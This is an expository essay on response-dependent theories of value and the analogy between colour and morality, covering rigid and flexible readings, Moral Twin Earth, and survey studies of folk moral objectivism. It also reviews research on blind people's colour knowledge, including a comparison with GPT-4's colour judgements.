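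The equations for "red" differ in the same way, with red′ experiences in place of approval. The two readings give these verdicts:

| What changes overnight | Flexible reading | Rigid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's red and green experiences swap | Grass becomes red and post boxes become green | Grass stays green but looks red; post boxes stay red but look green |
| Everyone comes to approve of cruelty to animals | Cruelty to animals becomes good | Cruelty to animals is no better than before, and people now approve of something bad |

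If surgeons really did operate tonight, the people who woke up tomorrow would be actual people too, so the rigid equation needs the word "now" to fix the time as well as the possible world. Vallentyne (1995) defines a rigid account this way in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*.

He also considers a different repair, idealising the responders. People who were fully informed, fully rational and benevolent would presumably not approve of cruelty, whatever had happened to the rest of us. But Vallentyne notes that most of us are neither perfectly rational nor fully benevolent, so it is not clear why such people's reactions should settle anything for us. Benevolence also looks like a moral requirement, which was Wright's difficulty with suitable judges.

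### Jokes, bitter tastes and kinship

The two readings agree about everything in our actual situation, so finding out what people now approve of can't settle which is right. *The Case against Evaluative Realism* (López de Sa 2006) describes a test that can. We imagine a situation in which the responders have changed but everything else is as similar as possible, and describe it without using the word we are testing. Then we ask whether the word would still apply to the same thing. If it would, the rigid equation is true in every possible situation, and the flexible one just happens to be true in ours. If it would not, the reverse holds.

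López de Sa applies the test to *The Simpsons*, which he considers extremely funny. He imagines that our sense of humour has changed so completely that the programme amuses nobody, even people who give it their full attention. Following the philosopher Gerald Lang, he thinks we would not take seriously the suggestion that it would still be funny. If so, "funny" takes the flexible reading, and López de Sa thinks "tasty", "comfortable" and "fashionable" do too. He grants that we could insist the programme was still funny and those people were missing it, but he thinks most of us don't want to.

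Railton (1998), in *Red, Bitter, Good*, examines the analogy between colour and value and, according to Yates, argues that "good" works more like "bitter" than like "red". We readily accept that something can be bitter for one creature and sweet for another. If everyone's sense of taste changed so that sugar tasted the way strong black coffee does now, it would be odd to say that sugar was still sweet but nobody could taste it properly any more.

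Railton supports this with a story about a future in which people reproduce by cloning and no longer think biological kinship matters. Ed is a clone of Ethan but grew up apart from him, and neither knows they are related. One day they share a taxi with a man called Bill. Ed would find a conversation with Bill more fulfilling than one with Ethan. Railton seems to expect us, with our feelings about family, to approve of Ed's talking to Ethan. On the rigid reading, that would be the better thing for Ed to do, and people of his time would have become insensitive to the value of kinship. But Railton thinks we should also admit that, from Ed's point of view, it would be better to talk to Bill. He concludes that we should relativise the equation: x is good for population P if and only if normal members of P would approve of x in normal conditions.

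The rigid reading can handle this case better than Railton allows. It holds our responses fixed, but not the facts we respond to, and what Ed cares about is one of those facts. Many of us, as we are now, would rather that Ed had a conversation he enjoyed than one with a relative he doesn't know he has and wouldn't care about. So we don't have to give his contemporaries' approval any authority in order to say that he should talk to Bill. Kinship may matter only because people care about it. That would make it different from an animal's pain, which matters even if nobody cares.

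The same reply works against López de Sa's main example of a moral value. He supposes that he is actually disposed to value a lie his friend Santi tells him, then imagines a situation in which his stricter view of lying means he would not value it even on reflection. He thinks the lie would not be good in that situation, and infers that "good" takes the flexible reading. But Santi would then be lying to someone who would object to the lie if he thought about it, which gives us, with our actual attitudes, a reason to think worse of it. The example therefore doesn't help us choose between the two readings, unlike Blackburn's, in which the animals object to their treatment just as much after the change as before.

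A serious drawback of relativising "good" to populations is that cruelty to animals is then good for any population whose normal members approve of it, and can become good for us if we change. The animals' responses don't count because they are not members of the population, and the responses of people who object don't count because they are not normal members. "Good for P" does describe one kind of judgement we make. Vallentyne points out that we sometimes assess people from their own perspective, and then it may be right to say that a slaveholder did well by the standards of his time. But we also want to say that slavery was wrong, and not just wrong for some population, which Railton's equation does not allow.

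### Whether the rigid reading makes value objective

The rigid reading keeps cruelty bad whatever anyone comes to feel, so it may seem to make badness independent of us, and Vallentyne argues that it does. Suppose we now disapprove of all and only the acts that fail to maximise happiness. Our disapproval is then a response to that feature of the acts. Since the rigid equation fixes the responders as we are now, the acts with this feature would still be the wrong ones even if everyone's feelings changed. Vallentyne concludes that wrongness is this feature, and that our responses help to explain what the word "wrong" means but are no part of what makes an act wrong.

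Vallentyne compares a rigid response-dependent theory to an explanation of "water" as the stuff with the chemical structure that the clear liquid in our rivers actually has. The explanation mentions rivers, but it picks out H2O, which would still be H2O if the rivers contained a different liquid. In the same way, he holds, a rigid response-dependent theory is a form of objectivism, and may pick out the very property that moral realists believe in.

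Vallentyne's argument assumes that two attributes are identical if nothing could have one without the other. Some philosophers distinguish attributes more finely. Every triangle has three sides and three angles, but having three sides does not seem to be the same attribute as having three angles. Spencer Smith (2024), in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, argues against identifying response-dependent properties with their grounds, the features they rest on. Vallentyne also allows the feature to be a long disjunction. If we disapprove of lying, stealing, polluting and much else, wrongness is the attribute of being a lie, a theft, an act of pollution, or any of the other things we disapprove of. Such an attribute may be objective, but there may be no reason to group those acts together apart from our disapproval.

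Metamers are similar in that they form an objective class, but only creatures with eyes like ours have a reason to pick it out. *Intrinsic properties and Eliezer's metaethics*, a forum post on a theory of moral goodness, illustrates the point with a key. Whether a key has the right shape to open a certain lock is an objective matter, and it could have that shape even if no such lock existed. *Moral Sentimentalism* borrows the term "response-enabled" from the philosopher Stephen Yablo for properties of this kind. The wrongness of torturing people for pleasure does not rest on facts about our emotions, so it would not change if our emotions did, but the facts it does rest on stand out to us only because of our emotions.

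Vallentyne's argument therefore shows that value on the rigid reading does not change when our feelings do, but it does not show that every creature would pick out the same values. If people who had come to approve of cruelty adopted the rigid equation, "we, as we actually are now" would refer to them, and they would be right to call cruelty "good" in their sense of the word. Vallentyne accepts that on this version moral words work like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking. He suggests that we might avoid this by tying "good" to the responses of the people who first used the word, but it is hard to see why their feelings should have more authority than ours.

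### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed this difficulty into an argument called Moral Twin Earth, in three papers from the early 1990s listed in *Good on Twin Earth*. The name comes from Hilary Putnam's story about a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H2O. Most philosophers think that people there would mean something different by "water" than we do, and that we would not contradict them by saying their rivers contained none.

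Holland (2001), in *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth*, used a moral version of the Twin Earth thought experiment against dispositional theories of value. In Yates's slightly altered telling, people on Earth judge an act good only if the agent does it out of duty, while people on Twin Earth judge an act good only if it has good consequences. On the rigid reading, our word "good" is tied to our approval and theirs to their approval. The words then apply to different acts and mean different things, so we no more disagree with the Twin Earthlings than we would about water. But we do seem to disagree with them, just as Kantians disagree with utilitarians on Earth. Holland also rejects Railton's relativised reading because of what it implies about cruelty, and concludes that the dispositional theory of value is false.

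James Dreier explains that if a moral word referred to the speaker's own moral system, speakers with different systems could not use it to contradict each other. In the same way, if he says "I do not live in Colorado" and his friend Alistair says "I live in Colorado", they do not contradict each other, because "I" refers to a different person each time. This may be acceptable for colour. Egan (2006), in *Secondary Qualities, Self-Locating Belief, and Sensible Relativism*, quotes Colin McGinn's view that we have no genuine disagreement with Martians who call an object green when we call it red, since colour words, like "poisonous", are relative to a kind of creature. It is much harder to accept that we would not disagree with Martians who thought it right to eat us. Koons raises the possibility that aliens with very different responses would be practising "schmorality" rather than morality,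 so that we and they would only be talking about different things.

Mark LeBar replied to Holland in 2005 that if the two planets differ morally, they must also differ in some non-moral way, which he takes to be psychological temperament. If this difference does not justify the difference in moral judgement, the Twin Earthlings' judgements are unjustified, and we need not worry that they conflict with ours. If it does, creatures with another temperament can have good reasons to approve of different acts, and it would be chauvinistic to fix value by our own responses. LeBar suspects that the puzzle arises because we bring intuitions shaped by our actual responses to a world where, by hypothesis, people respond differently.

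LeBar shows that we should not simply assume the Twin Earthlings are mistaken. But since their judgements are about a different subject, they do not contradict ours, whether or not they are justified, so he has not explained the apparent disagreement. He also needs to explain, without appealing to our disapproval of cruelty, what would make approval of it unjustified.

*Moral Kombat*, by Elliott and Isserow, argues that moral disagreement between communities creates no special problem for analytic naturalism, the view that we can analyse moral terms in naturalistic ones. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) suggests that if the conflict is not in the meaning of the words, it might lie in the decision about what to do. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know everything about what is good in our sense and in theirs, and still have to decide which of the two to consult before acting.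 Two people can therefore be in real conflict about what to do even if their words never contradict each other. That accounts for much of the feeling that we and the Twin Earthlings disagree. The case also suggests that the rigid equation leaves something out, since the visitor could accept it and still ask whether to do what is good.

### López de Sa and McDowell on motivation

McDowell compared values with colours partly to explain how a value could move us to act. López de Sa argues that the rigid reading undermines this explanation. In his version, the link between value and motivation is a necessary truth that we can know a priori: if something is good, we would want it on proper reflection, unless we suffered from weakness of will or something similar. If our feelings changed, however, we might not want, even on reflection, something that we would want as we are now. On the rigid reading,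 that thing would still be good but would not move us, so the link would not be necessary. The flexible reading preserves the link, because whatever leaves people unmoved on reflection is not good in their situation. But it makes goodness vary with people's feelings in a way that López de Sa thinks no realist should accept.

McDowell accepted the rigid reading but denied that it has this drawback. In his view, Mackie's target was the idea that a value would motivate anyone who recognised it, not that it would motivate everyone near it, including people blind to value. The "we" in López de Sa's statement should therefore also mean us as we actually are, with whatever capacities we need to recognise value, so a situation in which we lack those capacities is no counterexample. The sensitivity of human eyes to differences in wavelength is also contingent, and nobody thinks that this makes colours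 unreal.

This reply removes the inconsistency, but it assumes that when our responses differ from those of people in an imagined situation, we recognise value and they fail to see it. People who approved of cruelty could assume the same in their own favour. McDowell makes the assumption because he holds that value merits our responses and does not merely elicit them, so the explanation of why our responses are the right ones has to come from merit, not from the rigid reading.

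### If we do not converge

In these examples everyone in a given situation responds alike, but actual people may not, even after full reflection. Egan (2012) argues in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* that this leaves the dispositional theorist with two unattractive options. If a value has to be something that everyone is disposed to value, there may be no values, and the theory becomes an error theory like Mackie's. If each person or group has its own values, there is value-for-me and value-for-you but no plain value, and people who argue about what is valuable are talking about different things.

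Egan's solution builds on Lewis's account of beliefs about oneself. *Relativism of Values and De Se Attitudes* (Jabbari, Javadi and Legenhausen 2023) illustrates this account with two hunters. Hossein sees a bear coming up behind Ali and shouts a warning. Both men now believe that there is a bear behind Ali, but Ali runs and Hossein reaches for his gun. Ali has a further belief that he could express only by saying "there is a bear behind me". On Lewis's account, Ali believes this by ascribing to himself the property of having a bear behind him, and all belief works this way.

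On Egan's theory, to judge that honesty is valuable is to ascribe to oneself a disposition to desire to desire honesty. Everyone who makes the judgement ascribes the same disposition, so "valuable" has the same meaning for every speaker. To explain disagreement, Egan uses Robert Stalnaker's account of assertion, on which to assert something is to propose that everyone in the conversation accept it. If I tell you that honesty is valuable, I am inviting you to ascribe the disposition to yourself too, and you should refuse if you lack it.

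This gives people with different dispositions something to argue about, but it does not vindicate Blackburn. If a man would still value cruelty after full reflection, he is right about himself when he calls it valuable, and under this theory there is nothing else he could be wrong about. McDowell rejected relativism about ethics and insisted that the truth he defended was not merely truth for us.

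Jabbari and colleagues object that Egan's theory faces the same criticisms he made of contextualism, the rival view that the content of a value judgement varies with the speaker. One criticism was that the same content could be evaluative in one assertion and not in another. For example, a patient might tell a psychologist, as a plain report, that she is disposed to want to want revenge. If she instead called revenge valuable, she would seem to be ascribing the same disposition to herself, but she would also be endorsing revenge.

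### Creatures with quite different feelings

Imagine intelligent creatures descended from animals that ate their rivals' young. Nothing amuses them, pain does not horrify them, and they approve of tormenting captives even after calm reflection.

On the flexible reading, tormenting captives is good on their planet and nothing there is funny. If humans settled among them, we would have to decide whose responses counted. Vallentyne considers a rule that an act is permissible only if all the relevant responders approve of it, and impermissible only if all of them disapprove. Tormenting captives would then be neither. He thinks a theory can tolerate a few such cases, but a mixed society like this would have a great many.

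On the rigid reading, the torment is as bad there as it would be here, and a joke that would amuse us is funny even if only these creatures have ever heard it. They could learn to apply our words correctly by studying what we laugh at and condemn, much as a colour-blind person can sort paints with an instrument, but they might never see why they should care about the results. An evaluative word fixed by their own responses would not translate "good".

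It seems best to read "funny" flexibly and "cruel" rigidly. If a whole planet finds nothing funny, it matters little whether we call its jokes funny. But the captives' pain does not depend on how anyone responds to it. The rigid reading rightly implies that their torment is bad, but if badness consists in our disposition to disapprove, it gives the wrong reason. The torment is bad because of what it does to the captives. Vallentyne's version gives a better reason, since it identifies badness with the feature of the act that we disapprove of. But our feelings then explain only why we have a word for that feature, and badness is no longer much like a secondary quality.

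## Surveys: how ordinary people treat disagreement about colour, taste and morals

López de Sa thinks most of us would not call a programme funny if it amused nobody, and Blackburn thinks no change in our feelings could make cruelty good. These are claims about how people use words, and psychologists and philosophers have used surveys to test such claims since the early 2000s.

Researchers usually describe a disagreement and ask whether both people could be right. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), explain the reasoning with two examples. If one person says 2,377 is prime and another denies it, one of them must be wrong. But if one says January is a winter month and another says it is a summer month, both may be right, because they may live in different hemispheres. Someone who thinks both people can be right about a colour or a killing therefore seems to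 treat redness or wrongness as relative to the person judging. Researchers call "both can be right" the relativist answer and "at least one must be wrong" the objectivist answer.

### What philosophers took ordinary people to think

Most philosophers have assumed that ordinary people think of colours as they think of shapes, as properties that don't depend on us. *The Mind-Independence of Colour* (Allen 2007) describes a tradition at Oxford that denied this. William Kneale, one of its members, said that Locke's theory that colours are powers was only "an analysis of the plain man's use" of colour words. McDowell, who belonged to the same tradition, thought it a "gratuitous slur on perceptual common sense" to say that people ordinarily hold a view of colour that science could refute.

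Gareth Evans, another Oxford philosopher, argued for this view by asking whether a thing in the dark could have its colour just as we see it. If we try to imagine a tomato that is red in the dark, we end up imagining that we see it. We can think about shape without imagining how anything looks, because we have a rough theory of how solid bodies fill space and push one another. Evans thought we have no such theory of colour. Allen replies that we do, since we know something about how colours relate to one another and to other properties of material things.

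Philosophers who deny that colours are relations to perceivers also appeal to common experience, objecting that colours do not look like relations. Michael Tye, for example, says that the blueness of a rubber ball seems to belong to its surface just as its shape does.

### Colour, shape and taste

In 2010 Jonathan Cohen, who holds that colours are relations between objects and perceivers, and Shaun Nichols had students in an introductory logic class read about two aliens who speak fluent English but have different senses from ours. A human, Harry, says that a ripe tomato is red, while one of the aliens says that it is green. The students could side with Harry, side with the alien, or say that there is no fact of the matter because different people have different visual experiences. For the tomato, 47% chose the third answer. When Harry and the other alien disagreed about whether a compact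 disc was round or triangular, 30.9% chose it. For tastes such as sweet and bitter, a large majority did.

Roberts, Andow and Schmidtke (2014), in *Colour relationalism and the real deliverances of introspection*, doubted that the question was a good test, because almost a third of the students had chosen the third, relativist answer even about the shape of a disc. That answer included the statement that people have different visual experiences, which objectivists can also accept. Students might also have assumed that an alien with different eyes meant something different by "red". Some might have wanted to avoid blaming anyone, since a colour-blind man who calls a tomato green is mistaken but not at fault.

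Roberts and colleagues replaced the aliens with two people, Alex and Harry, who have normal eyesight and look at the same object in typical light. They asked 129 people whether there is an absolute fact about the object's colour, or its shape, regardless of how it appears to Alex and Harry. 72.3% agreed for colour and 85.9% for shape. Roberts and colleagues conclude that most people are objectivists about colour, and no less so than about shape.

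The first half of this conclusion is more secure than the second. The gap between colour and shape was 14 percentage points, almost the same as the 16 points Cohen and Nichols found. The 14-point gap was not statistically significant, but with only about 65 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference of this size. The gap was largest among people with postgraduate experience in philosophy, and Roberts and colleagues suggest that philosophers have absorbed Locke's idea that colours are less objective than shapes.

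Roberts and Schmidtke (2015), in *Relationalism about perceptible properties and the principle of charity*, asked similar questions about more qualities. Each of their 330 participants, none of whom had academic training in philosophy, considered disagreements about one quality. These are the average ratings, on a ten-point scale of agreement:

| Quality | There is an absolute fact of the matter | Both people are correct |
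|---|---|---|
| Shape | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Colour | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Sound | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Taste | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Likability | 4.4 | 8.1 |

In the first column, colour is next to shape and taste is close to likability. This fits Railton's view that "bitter" is more relative than "red". In the second column, colour is further from shape, and Roberts and Schmidtke attribute this to charity. People were more willing to say that both speakers were correct when one called a thing black and the other dark blue than when one called it yellow and the other blue. But the size of the disagreement made no difference to whether they thought there was a fact about the colour. Participants seem to have looked for a charitable way to count both speakers as right, such as supposing that they used a word slightly differently, and this is easier when the colours are similar.

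Charity does not explain the result for taste, because people were much less inclined to say there was an absolute fact about it. Yet they agreed about as strongly that the object really has a taste (8.0) as that it really has a shape (7.9). They apparently thought of taste as both real and relative, roughly as we would expect if they thought of it as a power.

The high rating for colour counts against Cohen, who would say both speakers may be right, but much less against Kneale and McDowell. If redness is a disposition to look red to normal people, whether a thing is red does not depend on how it looks to Alex and Harry in particular. Roberts and Schmidtke reply that Alex and Harry are normal observers in normal conditions, so anyone who accepted the dispositional theory should deny that there is an absolute fact. But a reader who learns that one man sees yellow where another sees blue will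 probably suspect that something is wrong with one of them, whatever the story says about their eyesight.

### Right and wrong

Early surveys about morality found mostly objectivist answers. Sarkissian and colleagues describe a 2004 survey in which Nichols asked participants about two men who disagree over whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. About 78% said that one man was right and the other wrong. In another 2004 study, every five- and seven-year-old said that only one of two children who disagreed about hitting and kicking could be right.

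Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, compared moral claims with other kinds. They first asked 50 Princeton students whether various statements were true, false or matters of opinion. They then chose statements on which each student had a firm view, and told the student that someone else had disagreed. Students scored 3 if they called the statement true or false and thought the other person was mistaken, and 1 if they called it an opinion and thought nobody need be mistaken. In a second experiment, with 76 students, they replaced the first question with one about whether the statement could have a correct answer.

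| Kind of statement | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Artistic taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

Answers about ethics varied widely between issues, which the average does not show. In the second experiment, 83% said there could be a correct answer about whether robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong, but only 22% said so about abortion. Only 9 of the 76 students gave the same answer to this question for all eight moral statements.

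### From a classmate to an alien

In these studies, people had no reason to think that the person who disagreed was very different from themselves. Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that this explained the objectivist answers. Similarly, asking two Americans what season January falls in would not reveal whether they know that seasons depend on the hemisphere.

They asked 223 students in New York about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds him unattractive, and Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case a classmate thinks the act is wrong, but someone else thinks it is permissible. For one group of students, the person who disagreed was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For another, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon. For the rest, it was a Pentar, an alien with no interest in friendship or love whose main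 goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

Sarkissian and colleagues then tested several explanations of this result. The same pattern appeared, though more weakly, among 151 students in Singapore, which counts against the explanation that American students think it impolite to criticise other cultures. The averages also fell, from 5.2 to 4.3 to 3.7, when 61 students considered all three judges side by side, which suggests that the differences were not a slip that people would correct if they noticed it. The students were not relativists about everything. When a Mamilon and a classmate disagreed about whether pasta grows on trees or Napoleon rode into battle in a helicopter, the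 average was 5.5, compared with 3.3 when they disagreed about whether it was wrong to rob the Red Cross or to break a promise to take a sick child to surgery.

In another experiment, the killer and the stabber were either American or Algerian. Their nationality made little difference, but the identity of the judge still mattered. On the flexible reading of "wrong", an act's wrongness depends on the feelings of people where it happens, so moving the act could change the answer. The results fit the rigid reading better, if each judge's "wrong" refers to the responses of the judge's own group. But the test is weak, because Algerians also condemn killing children.

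The answers about the Pentar also bear on the Moral Twin Earth argument, which relies on our sense that we would really disagree with people whose moral words were tied to different feelings. Many of these students apparently had no such sense about the Pentar.

Respondents may only have been making allowances for the alien, since a creature that cares mainly about pentagons may not understand what being killed means for a child. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, varied the alien's capacity to understand the harmful action and again found high rates of objectivism. Many people therefore seem willing to call even an alien wrong if it understands what it is approving of.

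Joshua Knobe, one of Sarkissian's co-authors, gives a different explanation in the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010). He thinks people become more relativist the more seriously they consider other points of view. Earlier studies had linked relativist answers to openness to experience and to being in one's twenties. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) likewise reports that younger people attribute less objectivity to moral statements than older people do, so student samples probably overstate how relativist the public is.

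### Offering more answers

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) identify a flaw in the usual method. Someone who thinks each culture determines its own morality will say that one of two disagreeing Americans is wrong, because the view of most Americans settles the matter. Earlier researchers would have counted this as an objectivist answer. Pölzler and Wright therefore added a second case, in which the two people come from different cultures and each agrees with the majority at home. They also explained to participants the difference between judging an act and making a claim about the nature of morality, and analysed only the 117 out of 172 who had taken enough care.

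In Pölzler and Wright's survey, participants denied that there are objective moral truths in about 77% of their answers to general questions and almost 90% of their answers about particular examples. When asked what morality is most like, 46% chose social conventions, 28% personal taste, 11% religion and 10% science or mathematics. Objectivist answers were most common for the claim that men who violently punish their children are cruel, but even there they made up only 28%.

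These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, 79% said there could be a correct answer about whether racial discrimination is wrong. For a similar statement about refusing to hire someone because of their race, only 2% of answers in Pölzler and Wright's study were objectivist. American opinion can hardly have changed so much in eleven years, so the answers must depend heavily on the questions. Most of the study's tasks offered four answers that denied objective moral truth and only two that affirmed it. Pölzler and Wright admit that this could bias the results, but report that the same method gave mostly objectivist answers about science.

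They also left out response-dependence because they did not expect it to be popular. The closest answer option was that an act is wrong only if most people in the culture believe it is. That makes wrongness depend on what people actually think, whereas a basic equation makes it depend on how they would respond in suitable conditions.

### Whether "wrong" is closer to "red", "bitter" or "square"

None of these researchers asked the same people the same question about all four words, so any comparison is rough. When the people who disagree are alike and the act is a robbery or a murder, answers about "wrong" are close to those about "red" and "square". When the issue is abortion or assisted dying, they are closer to answers about taste. Answers about "wrong" therefore vary more from case to case than answers about any of the other three words.

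Perceived agreement may explain part of this. According to *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* (2014), Goodwin and Darley found in later work that people judge a moral claim more objective when they think more people accept it. Nearly everyone agrees that robbery is wrong and that tomatoes are red, but people disagree about abortion and about whether olives taste good. Participants may therefore be reporting how much agreement they expect, which would tell us little about the concepts themselves.

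People's answers about colour may also depend on who disagrees. Cohen and Nichols, whose scenarios involved aliens with different senses, found far more relativism about colour than Roberts and colleagues, whose scenarios involved two people with normal sight. But the questions were also worded differently, and relativism about shape was higher with the aliens too, so the comparison only weakly suggests that answers about colour resemble answers about morals in this respect.

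### What "both can be right" may mean

People who say that both sides can be right may mean that neither is to blame. Roberts and colleagues raised this worry and supported it with their finding that participants who denied an absolute fact about colour also tended to deny that anyone was at fault. The finding is weak support, because a sincere relativist would also see no fault where there was no mistake.

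To separate truth from good reasons, Sarkissian and colleagues asked 90 students either whether one of two beliefs must be incorrect or whether one of the believers must lack good reason. On moral questions, the students asked about truth tended not to say that the Mamilon or the classmate must be incorrect (an average of 2.93 out of 7), but those asked about reasons were more inclined to say that one of them must lack good reason (4.4). So the first group were probably not just granting that both beliefs were reasonable, though they may still have been excusing the Mamilon, since someone brought up in a warrior culture could hold a belief for bad reasons without being to blame.

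Other students in this experiment considered the disputes about pasta trees and Napoleon's helicopter, and their average rating for the statement that one of the beliefs must be incorrect was only 4.67. If people hesitate to call a belief in Napoleon's helicopter incorrect, their hesitation about a moral belief is poor evidence of relativism. Roberts and colleagues cite a 1960 survey in which about 80% of philosophy students at the beginning of term seemed to think truth was relative. When the researchers asked further, students who said something was true for one person and false for another usually meant only that one person believed it and the other did not.

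Even a perfect survey of opinion would not settle what a word refers to. Someone who had never heard of the southern hemisphere would say that January is simply a winter month, but the seasons would still depend on the hemisphere. Similarly, Byrne and Hilbert (2017) point out that one thing can be poisonous to one person and not to another, though people often call a mushroom poisonous without thinking about whom it would harm.

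Surveys are better evidence about the premise of Mackie's error theory, that people who make moral judgements claim to describe objective values. If Goodwin and Darley's participants are typical, an error theory might be true of what most people say about robbery but not about abortion.

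## Studies of people who lack the sense or the feeling

People blind from birth still grow up using the word "red", and people who are hardly troubled by a stranger's pain still grow up using the word "wrong". They are the nearest human cases of someone who uses a response-dependent concept without having the response. Surveys about redness or wrongness include few such people.

Locke thought that people born blind could not understand colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, describe his example of a blind person who learns to call marigolds yellow but thinks that "yellow" refers to their texture. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* recounts Locke's report of a blind man who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that blind people could learn a statue's shape from a description, because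 they know shape by touch, but could not learn its colour that way.

### Colour knowledge without sight

In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and two colleagues compared 20 adults blind from birth with 19 sighted adults. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt 2021) describes three experiments. In the first, participants named a common colour for various objects and judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. According to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), a blind participant who called polar bears black gave a sensible reason, which was that the colour would help them absorb heat.

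However, the two groups largely agreed about which kinds of things have a consistent colour. Both expected two strawberries to be the same colour, and two stop signs as well, since a stop sign's colour serves a purpose. They thought two books were less likely to match.

Blind participants might have learned this from hearing people talk about strawberries and stop signs. The second experiment therefore used imaginary objects from a remote island, such as a green gem used for power and a yellow device that sprayed odourless chemicals in the home. Blind and sighted participants judged how likely the next object of the same kind was to be the same colour, and their ratings were almost identical. With familiar objects, the blind group had drawn a slightly weaker distinction between natural things and things like cars. That difference disappeared with the imaginary objects, which suggests that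 blind participants lacked some facts about particular familiar objects but did not have a different idea of how colour works.

In the third experiment, participants explained why things have the colours they do. About a third of each group said that natural things just are that way, and a similar number mentioned processes such as photosynthesis. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts, which is the opposite of what Locke would have expected.

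These answers show that blind people understand how colours are distributed among things. But someone who thought colours were odourless varnishes could have given many of the same answers, and Locke worried about such mistakes. Other studies come closer to addressing this worry. Kim, Elli and Bedny cite earlier research on Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colours belong to physical things and that people can perceive them only with their eyes.

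In *Why blueberries are blue*, Kim and Bedny asked 20 blind and 15 sighted people to choose between two colour words for imaginary objects. Some objects were one colour outside and another inside, and others changed colour between day and night. Both groups preferred the outside colour and the daytime colour, but switched to the night-time colour for objects intended for use at night. Both groups were in effect choosing the conditions for a basic equation, and they chose the same ones.

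The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts notes that blind people can also tell that red is closer to orange than to green. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age share the common impression that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Blind people's brains seem to store some of this knowledge differently. *Towards Strong Inference* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people judged the similarity of colour words. Activity reflected these similarities in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related regions of blind people's brains.

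Blind people can know who responds to colour, which viewing conditions count and how the colours resemble one another, although they have never had the responses themselves. Anyone who accepts Revelation, the belief that seeing a colour fully reveals its nature, will say that blind people still don't know what yellow is. Without Revelation, there is little reason to deny that they have the concept of yellow.

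### What blind people miss

In the 2019 study of animals, 20 blind and 20 sighted adults sorted the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The first column of figures below shows how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second gives the correlation between the two groups' piles, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Feature | Ease of description | Agreement between blind and sighted groups |
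|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about the animals' colour, although colour is the easiest feature to describe. If blind people mainly memorised what sighted people told them, the groups should have agreed most about it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people work out much of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. This also explains some of their mistakes. Half of the blind participants said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted ones said hippos have skin. But an animal's kind is a poor guide to its colour, because nobody could work out from what else they know about polar bears, swans and sheep that all three are white.

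Kim and colleagues admit that they cannot fully rule out Locke's explanation, that blind people only associate a colour word with another word. On either explanation, blind people are most disadvantaged when they apply colour words to particular things. A blind person who wants to know whether an unfamiliar bird is red has to ask someone who can see it, or use an instrument whose makers relied on sighted people.

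Blind people may know a thing's colour without treating it as important. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. That is reasonable, since colour doesn't help a blind person find a lemon in a fruit bowl.

### Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4

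Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), compared 19 blind and 59 sighted adults with a text-only version of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They asked both the people and the model how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps one object serve its purpose but is irrelevant or distracting for the other.

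The blind participants, the sighted participants and GPT-4 all assigned more colours to the objects that benefit from them. To measure agreement more closely, Hauptman and colleagues used 40 of the sighted participants as a reference group. The other sighted participants' answers correlated with the reference group's at an average of 0.72, and the blind participants' at an average of 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated with those of both blind and sighted participants at an average of about 0.5.

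A finer test measured how many more colours people assigned to one object in a pair than to the other. On this measure GPT-4 agreed fairly well with blind people (0.60), but its agreement with sighted people (0.23) was not statistically significant. But Hauptman and colleagues point out that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, whereas blind people often disagree with sighted people about such arbitrary facts. GPT-4 has processed far more text than anyone could read, so it may have less need to infer colours from an object's purpose. *Statistical or Embodied?*, published in *Cognitive Science* the same year, makes a related comparison using colour metaphors.

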